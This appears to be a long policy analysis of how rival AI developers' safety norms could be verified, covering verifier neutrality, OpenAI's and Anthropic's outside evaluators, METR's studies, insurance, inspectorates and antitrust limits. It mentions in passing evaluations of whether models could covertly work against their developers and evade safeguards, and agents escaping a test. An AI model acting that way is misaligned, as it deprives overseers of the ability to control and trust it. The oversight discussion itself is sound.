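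The waiting period might need less help than its place in the table suggests. A company gains so little from one breach that a modest chance of detection would be enough for patient rivals to keep the norm, and perhaps a few confidential interviews and a sample of job records could provide it. At present the chance may be close to zero, since only the company's own staff could report a breach. A verifier that raised it to one in four would satisfy the formula for patient rivals, even with a 5% false-alarm rate, provided that a confirmed breach ended the others' cooperation.

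## What makes a verifier neutral

A one-in-four chance of detection keeps rivals honest only if they hear and believe the verifier's findings. Suppose a verifier notices 40% of breaches, but the company under inspection can suppress half of those findings. Its rivals then hear of only 20% of breaches, just under the 21% needed to keep patient developers honest when 5% of honest periods end in a false alarm. A verifier that favours one company also does harm by raising false alarms about the others.

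### Neutral, independent, competent and trusted

A verifier is independent if the company it checks cannot control its methods or conclusions. It is neutral if it checks all rivals by the same rules and gains nothing from what it finds. It is competent if it would probably notice a breach and seldom report one that did not happen. It is trusted if the rivals believe its findings enough to act on them.

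A verifier can have some of these qualities without the others. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each was competent and independent of the company it was testing, but neither was neutral, because each could gain from a competitor's faults. A charity that checked every developer by the same rules, but let each one veto its report, would be neutral but not independent. A retired judge might be neutral and independent but unable to read a training log. Trust is other people's opinion of the verifier, so it can be higher or lower than the verifier deserves.

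Outsiders can judge a good deal of this from contracts and accounts, by asking six questions:

1. **Who appoints the verifier?** A company should not be able to choose its own checker or dismiss one it dislikes.
2. **Who pays?** The money should come from a common fund or the state, and the amount should not depend on the findings.
3. **What other business do they do together?** The verifier should not sell anything else to the companies it checks, or sell their products.
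4. **What access does the verifier have by right?** The rules should settle this in advance, and the verifier should decide which records to read and whom to interview.
5. **Who controls publication?** The verifier should need nobody's permission to publish its verdict. A company may ask it to remove secrets, but someone else should settle any dispute about what is secret.
6. **Do all rivals face the same checker and the same rules?**

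Strictly speaking, the questions about access and publication test independence, but they also bear on neutrality, because a verifier that relies on a company's goodwill to get access or to publish has something to gain by pleasing it. A verifier can fail several of these tests and still report the truth, though its readers then have to trust it more.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays a verifier comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many of its plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who could expect to lose the client after honestly reporting bad results.

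Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system for two years. They took 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system. The rest carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
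- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters reduced it most.

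Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports therefore seem to have come more from the arrangement than from the auditors' character. The regulator later adopted random assignment.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the lottery, and they would be the hardest part to copy in AI. A technician can put a second probe into a chimney a few weeks later, but nobody can go back and measure what a company's researchers were doing with a model in July. A lottery also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and frontier AI has only a handful. Paying auditors from a central fund would be easier to copy.

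### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the limits set out in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

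| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage that scores a model's attempts at tasks, and OpenAI's monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
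| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unflattering. The same principle governs Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. If an employee tells Apollo something and OpenAI declines to confirm it formally, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined, as thezvi quotes from its announcement,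 so readers would know that evidence is missing but not what it is.

The rules about staff are more worrying. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR article, reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not confidentially report a breach through Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

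OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are examining. This focus has some merit, because six people could answer a specific question in the four months they might otherwise spend learning their way around a large company. But OpenAI helps choose the question and also chooses the people they interview, so the assessors are least likely to find what the company has overlooked or would rather not discuss.

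Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to verification. thezvi compares it to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. So Goodfire is probably not desperate to please OpenAI, but an assessor that might later be owned by the company it assesses would fail the test about other business.

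METR has more freedom than the table suggests, because it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the chosen training run. But none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows a rule that its rivals also follow. The agreements may give the public better information about OpenAI's models without giving Anthropic or Google any new reason to slow down.

### The fight over publication

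Amodei wrote in September that embedded evaluators should publish their key findings without the company having editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over full reports and redacts only confidential information.

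One proposal to protect trade secrets would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable, but it makes comparison harder because nobody would see two rivals at once. A single organisation could solve this by sending a separate team to each company with the same instructions. Another proposal, to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, would do more harm, since few employees would speak frankly in front of a colleague sent to observe.

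Evaluators had less freedom in earlier evaluations. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed at the top of its post announcing the results that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. But evaluators have also published findings unfavorable to companies. Anthropic provided non-public material for one review, in which METR (2026) judged that the company's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

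A developer can influence an evaluator's report without a formal veto. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was planned to take two days at OpenAI but grew to six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood Research praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. Any evaluator that needs an invitation for its next investigation has the same worry, however honest it is, and guaranteed access would largely remove that worry.

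### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, so Accenture earns money from Anthropic's success as well as from checking its safety. Accenture therefore fails the tests on appointment, payment and other business.

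More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions. The evaluators ask for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also say that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition that Accenture doesn't meet. The evaluators who wrote the letter have their own stake in this, since they compete with large consultancies for the work.

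The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had this conflict at the energy company Enron, where it earned $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

Accenture still has advantages as a verifier. It has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small nonprofit that lost access to a leading developer might have little left to evaluate. It can also hire and train far more people. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic admits that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money. These pilots could meet the open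 letter's condition, but Anthropic would still choose who evaluates it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with external assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

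Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a real rule about confidential information while telling evaluators something they needed to know. Developers need such rules, and evaluators would get less access if staff ignored them. But OpenAI ruled on a dispute to which it was a party, and nobody outside the company has seen enough to decide whether it applied its rules fairly.

The dismissals may discourage others from speaking, whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. A verifier that relies on interviews to check a waiting period can learn little from employees who are afraid to talk. An agreement could list what employees may tell the verifier, so that they would not have to guess, and let an outside arbitrator decide disputes.

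### METR's study of Anthropic

The most revealing outside study of a frontier developer so far appeared on 5 November. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR, which conducted the study, scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes that METR received most of what it requested, although Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

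The estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, comes from this study. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it very tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

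The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a company does not move 12 times as fast just because each engineer finishes certain tasks 12 times as fast.

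An outsider could not have reached the main result from public information. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included models that were not yet on sale. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a sustained doubling. After reading the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, though this was not an official finding. Anthropic said it would publish its own assessment.

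In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

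Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full. His argument is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public and competitors, but a weaker reason to let Anthropic alone decide what to remove. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

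METR does well on financial independence. It is funded by donations and takes no fee for evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units they bill by), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It has also come closest to applying the same checks to several rivals. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the company. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Participation was voluntary, and xAI did not take part.

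### Licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

All these arrangements depend on a developer's consent. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market that would remove the need for it. The government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Every developer must buy supervision from one of these regulators. The regulators compete by finding cheaper and better methods, and the government inspects them and withdraws the licence of any that fail. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to buy this supervision.

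The scheme would draw on technical skill that governments lack, and regulators could change their methods without a new law. But developers would choose their regulators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors, and might prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That works for frequent harms such as fraud, but for a catastrophe that might happen once in 20 years, a lenient regulator and a strict one could have identical records for a long time.

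California legislators have considered parts of this idea. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would give developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. AB 1405 would create a public register of auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. A register would help customers and officials notice a bad auditor, but it would not change who pays the auditors.

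Illinois's SB 315 more directly requires audits. A legal duty prevents developers from refusing all scrutiny, but it does not make auditors neutral if developers can still choose and pay them. Legislators could combine these ideas with the Gujarat system by licensing a pool of verifiers, assigning them by lottery and paying them from a fund to which all frontier developers contribute. This would pass most of the six tests without a new inspectorate.

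### Insurers and government inspectors

An insurer might check more carefully than an auditor on a fixed fee, because it has its own money at stake. Kvist, Dattani and Wang (2025) argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* that insurers could set standards for AI companies, audit them and charge riskier companies more. Steam boiler insurers, for example, have inspected the boilers they cover since the 19th century, because they have to pay when one explodes. Kvist and Dattani founded a business that insures AI systems, so they would benefit if their proposal were adopted.

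An insurer pays no more than its policy limit, however much damage an accident does. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected cost is only $10 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. It also has little reason to care about breaches that don't lead to claims, such as when a developer ignores a waiting period and nothing goes wrong. Insurance therefore suits rules about containment and break-ins, where victims can sue, better than rules about the pace of research.

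A government inspectorate could pass the tests on appointment and payment, and Congress or a state legislature could give it a legal right of access. A public body without that right is in much the same position as a nonprofit. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before its release. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Governments are not automatically neutral, because they buy AI from some of these companies and an administration may want a particular one to succeed.

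### Objections

Inspectors who spend years inside a company may be captured by it, coming to see things its way or hoping for a job there. The danger is greater for embedded evaluators than for occasional visitors, because embedded evaluators depend every day on the goodwill of the people around them. Rotation reduces this risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another site after a maximum of seven years, and a verifier of AI companies could rotate its evaluators after one. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A law could also bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after checking it. Such bans make it harder to recruit evaluators, since most people with the right skills either come from the frontier developers or could earn much more there.

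Most conduct norms can be verified without making developers wait for approval. To verify a waiting period, for example, an inspector reads records while work continues. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, has warned against a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. That comparison fits a regime in which officials must approve each model before its release. The objection also applies more to rules that require a test before internal use than to most conduct norms. For those rules, a fixed deadline would limit the delay, and once it passed the company could go ahead unless the verifier had found a specific problem.

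The supply of skilled evaluators limits verification more than money does. Placing six resident evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, plus others to relieve and support them. Even at $1 million a year for each resident, that would cost $30 million, less than half of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, as always, is money, but he was asking who should pay, which is a harder problem than raising the amount. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents, because there are more sources of variation. Norms that can be checked against dates and logs would make better use of scarce experts than norms that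 require judging how dangerous a model is.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only when regulations compel companies to act on them, and that without such regulations, evaluation draws effort away from getting them passed. A company can point to its assessors when legislators ask what it is doing. But according to WXPR, METR's study raised concern among at least some readers about recursive self-improvement, which some people in the field want new regulation to restrict. The paper's objection is strongest against assessments like Goodfire's, whose main audience is the company itself, and weaker against a verifier that publishes unwelcome results.

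### Who checks the verifier

A verifier can be honest and still miss things. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators' tools also need evaluation. Attackers also target verifiers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

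A second team could repeat a random sample of the verifier's checks without seeing its answers, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Where the evidence no longer exists, the company and an outside referee could plant harmless imitation breaches in the records and count how many the verifier finds. If it found 12 out of 20, the best estimate of its detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36 to 81%. Rivals could then use a measured detection rate instead of guessing, although real breaches might be harder to find than planted ones.

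The law that restricted American accountants' consulting also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them. A similar board for AI verifiers would be small, because it would examine only their methods and a sample of their cases. Someone would have to oversee the board too, but each further layer of oversight needs access to fewer secrets and can work more openly. Rival developers are well placed to do some of the oversight, since each could comment on the verifier's published methods and has a reason to complain if another gets easier treatment.

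The table applies the six tests to the main arrangements. For the proposals that do not yet exist, it gives the most likely form.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Other business | Access | Publication | Same checker and rules for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire | Differs for each assessor, partly limited to approved staff | Assessors publish after OpenAI's redactions | No |
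| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group | Employee-like in principle, details unsettled | Unsettled | No |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | Donors | Free access and tokens | Most of what METR requested | METR's conclusions, with most of the key evidence redacted | No |
| METR's report on four developers | METR, with each company's consent | Donors | Free access and tokens | Voluntary | METR, but companies approve the use of non-public evidence | Yes, for those that took part |
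| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The licence could forbid it | By law | Depends on the licence | Same minimum rules, different checkers |
| Mandatory audits | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | The developer | The law could forbid it | By law | Depends on the law | Same duty, different checkers |
| Liability insurer | The developer and insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurance itself | A condition of cover | Usually private | No |
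| Government inspectorate | The state | Taxpayers or a levy | The state may be a customer | By law | The state | Yes |
| Licensed pool with a lottery | Chance | A common fund | The licence could forbid it | By law | The verifier, except for agreed secrets | Same rules, rotating checkers |

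## What antitrust law and national borders change

A verifier needs a rule to check, but rival developers may break antitrust law just by agreeing on one. In the United States, competitors risk violating it if they jointly decide when to release their products. American laws and licences also have little force over developers in China.

### How a court might treat a coordinated pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

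A coordinated pause looks like a restriction of output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, shows that the antitrust risk varies among the versions Alaga and Schuett designed. A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement, so it risks little. A contract to pause carries the greatest risk. With a mutual auditor, each company signs only with the auditor. This arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A pause required by law carries no antitrust risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

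Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A court might still apply the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that judges sometimes do so when an arrangement is unfamiliar or an industry cannot offer its product without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, must agree on the rules of the game. But the court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

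Lawyers disagree about how this applies to AI. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have harmed their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated later releases as a side effect. Lawrence's defence seems strongest for a short delay while companies finish a shared safety test. It is weaker for an agreement on the pace of progress, because there is no separate project for the restriction to serve.

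On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three companies publicly supported it. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying users across the country.

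Public praise for a proposal is weak evidence of an agreement, since Musk, for one, promised nothing specific. Courts have also refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch and imitate each other. The antitrust class action continues, however, and Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November that the judge had refused to let xAI separate itself from the case. That ruling is procedural and does not mean that the companies broke the law.

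Even a weak antitrust case can discourage developers from cooperating. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials think. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court.

### Norms that carry less risk

The table ranks forms of cooperation by their likely legal risk in the United States. It draws on Felstead and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which separates technical exchanges from discussions of pace and release dates. The waiting period's rank is more speculative than the others.

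| What competitors do | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports, model flaws and defences | Low | The information is technical and need not reveal business plans |
| Test each other's models | Low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Adopt a minimum safety standard | Low to moderate | The standard might exclude small companies |
| Agree on a waiting period | Moderate to high | It delays future products, although it does not restrict current sales |
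| Share release dates and training plans | High | Rivals could use them to match each other's pace |
| Agree to pause training or releases | Highest | It restricts output directly |

Incident sharing has the best precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. In 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. If OpenAI told its rivals how its agents had escaped from a test, the warning would be much like one about a cyber threat. The company would take a greater antitrust risk if it also told them when it planned to resume training.

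A shared safety standard carries less antitrust risk if companies remain free to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions more than the law required, after they had worked together on the technology to do so. AI developers could agree to wait at least 14 days before using a new model for capability research. If they also agreed that nobody would wait longer, their agreement would be more like the carmakers' and would also make AI less safe.

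### A verifier as an information barrier

If rivals check each other's compliance with a waiting period, they have to see each other's research plans, which is a legal risk as well as a commercial one. A third party could instead receive each company's job records and tell the others only whether that company had complied. That would greatly reduce the exchange of sensitive information, but it would not make the agreement legal. If a court considered the waiting period an illegal restriction of output, the verifier's contract would be evidence against the companies.

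A common intermediary can also increase antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent appeals court rulings on software that recommends prices to competing sellers. Both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. The claim survived where it did and failed where the software used each client's data separately. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived claims against shared pricing software that emphasised non-public data and common price recommendations.

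These cases concern prices, but a plaintiff could use the same reasoning against a verifier. A verifier would be safer judging each developer against a fixed rule, using only that developer's records. One that compared everyone's unreleased models and told each company how long to wait would be much closer to the pricing software. This is another reason to prefer a published threshold to a vague trigger. If a waiting period applies to models that advance the industry's frontier, somebody has to compare rivals' secret test scores to know when it begins, and a published threshold would avoid that comparison.

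Even a one-word verdict can reveal something. If the verifier announces that Google has completed a waiting period, rivals learn that Google recently finished training an important model. The verifier could hide the timing by publishing one joint statement about all developers every three months. But then it might report a breach three months late, after the company that broke the rule had already benefited.

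### Guidance, safe harbours and legislation

Amodei asked the US government in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. OpenAI is probably right that most safety conversations need no waiver, but the same reasoning does not extend to an agreement to slow down.

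Officials disliked the idea of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations, which could keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow companies to cooperate on safety, and offered to meet frontier developers to discuss their concerns. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the two agencies' antitrust work, also saw no need for special treatment. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

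The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether cooperation on safety needs protection from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption, but many welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another doubted, because of the engineers' case, that the agencies may weigh other benefits against a loss of competition. That expert still preferred guidance to legislation because officials can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

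The quickest form of guidance is a business review letter. A company describes its plan, and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. A request about a waiting period could include the exact rule, the verifier's contract and a list of the information that rivals would receive.

General guidelines would help more companies. The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines contained safe harbours, conditions under which officials normally presumed that cooperation was legal. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could replace it. Neither would cover an agreement among all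 the frontier developers, because no comparable rival would remain outside it. To cover such an agreement, new guidelines would need a safe harbour based on what the companies do.

Guidance affects only how the agencies enforce the law. A judge may find it persuasive, but the subscribers in California could still sue. Only Congress can provide protection from private lawsuits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some to research partnerships. Courts must judge these partnerships by the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it probably doesn't cover a pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also considers this protection only partial. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a demonstrated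 risk, have a time limit and are open to review.

The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would permit companies to exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. It would suit incident reporting well, but it is doubtful that "assistance" could include a promise to stop training.

The simplest solution is to make the norm a legal duty. If Congress required a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed in November, developers would need neither an agreement with each other nor an antitrust exemption. Ferguson might still object that the duty burdens new competitors. In late November the waiting period was still a proposal, and the companies appeared to have no exemption or new guidelines that would protect a joint slowdown.

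American permission would not apply in Europe. According to Mayer Brown, EU law lets officials act against coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information without proving there was a formal agreement. Developers that sell in both markets might therefore also need advice from Brussels.

### What neutrality can mean between the United States and China

Within one country, a verifier can be neutral by having no stake in the result, but few bodies would seem neutral to both the American and Chinese governments. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American nonprofit that depends on American donors, and American officials would trust a Chinese state laboratory even less. Experts from a third country might have divided loyalties if their government depended on one side for chips or protection.

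Two weaker kinds of neutrality are more practical. A joint body can have equal numbers of staff from each side who see the same evidence. Or the method can be open to inspection, so that each side can test a device without trusting its operator.

Under mutual inspection, each government sends its own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to each other's missile factories. But if Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre to check a norm, they might also learn about military work and commercial secrets. Governments can also fail to agree on the number of visits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much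 uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

An international agency could give both sides the same report and spare them direct visits by a rival government. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Its full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leaders above all, so the precedent is weaker than it seems. Daley imagines a smaller body, a technical secretariat that both governments run. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site only if the evidence suggested a breach.

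A third approach relies on hardware that both sides can examine. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the calculations to check them. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo sells this kind of engineering work, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but Lucid's arrangement lets outsiders publish unfavourable results. The devices would also have to work in data centres, which are far larger than a rack, and with Chinese chips. American and Soviet scientists set a useful precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods.

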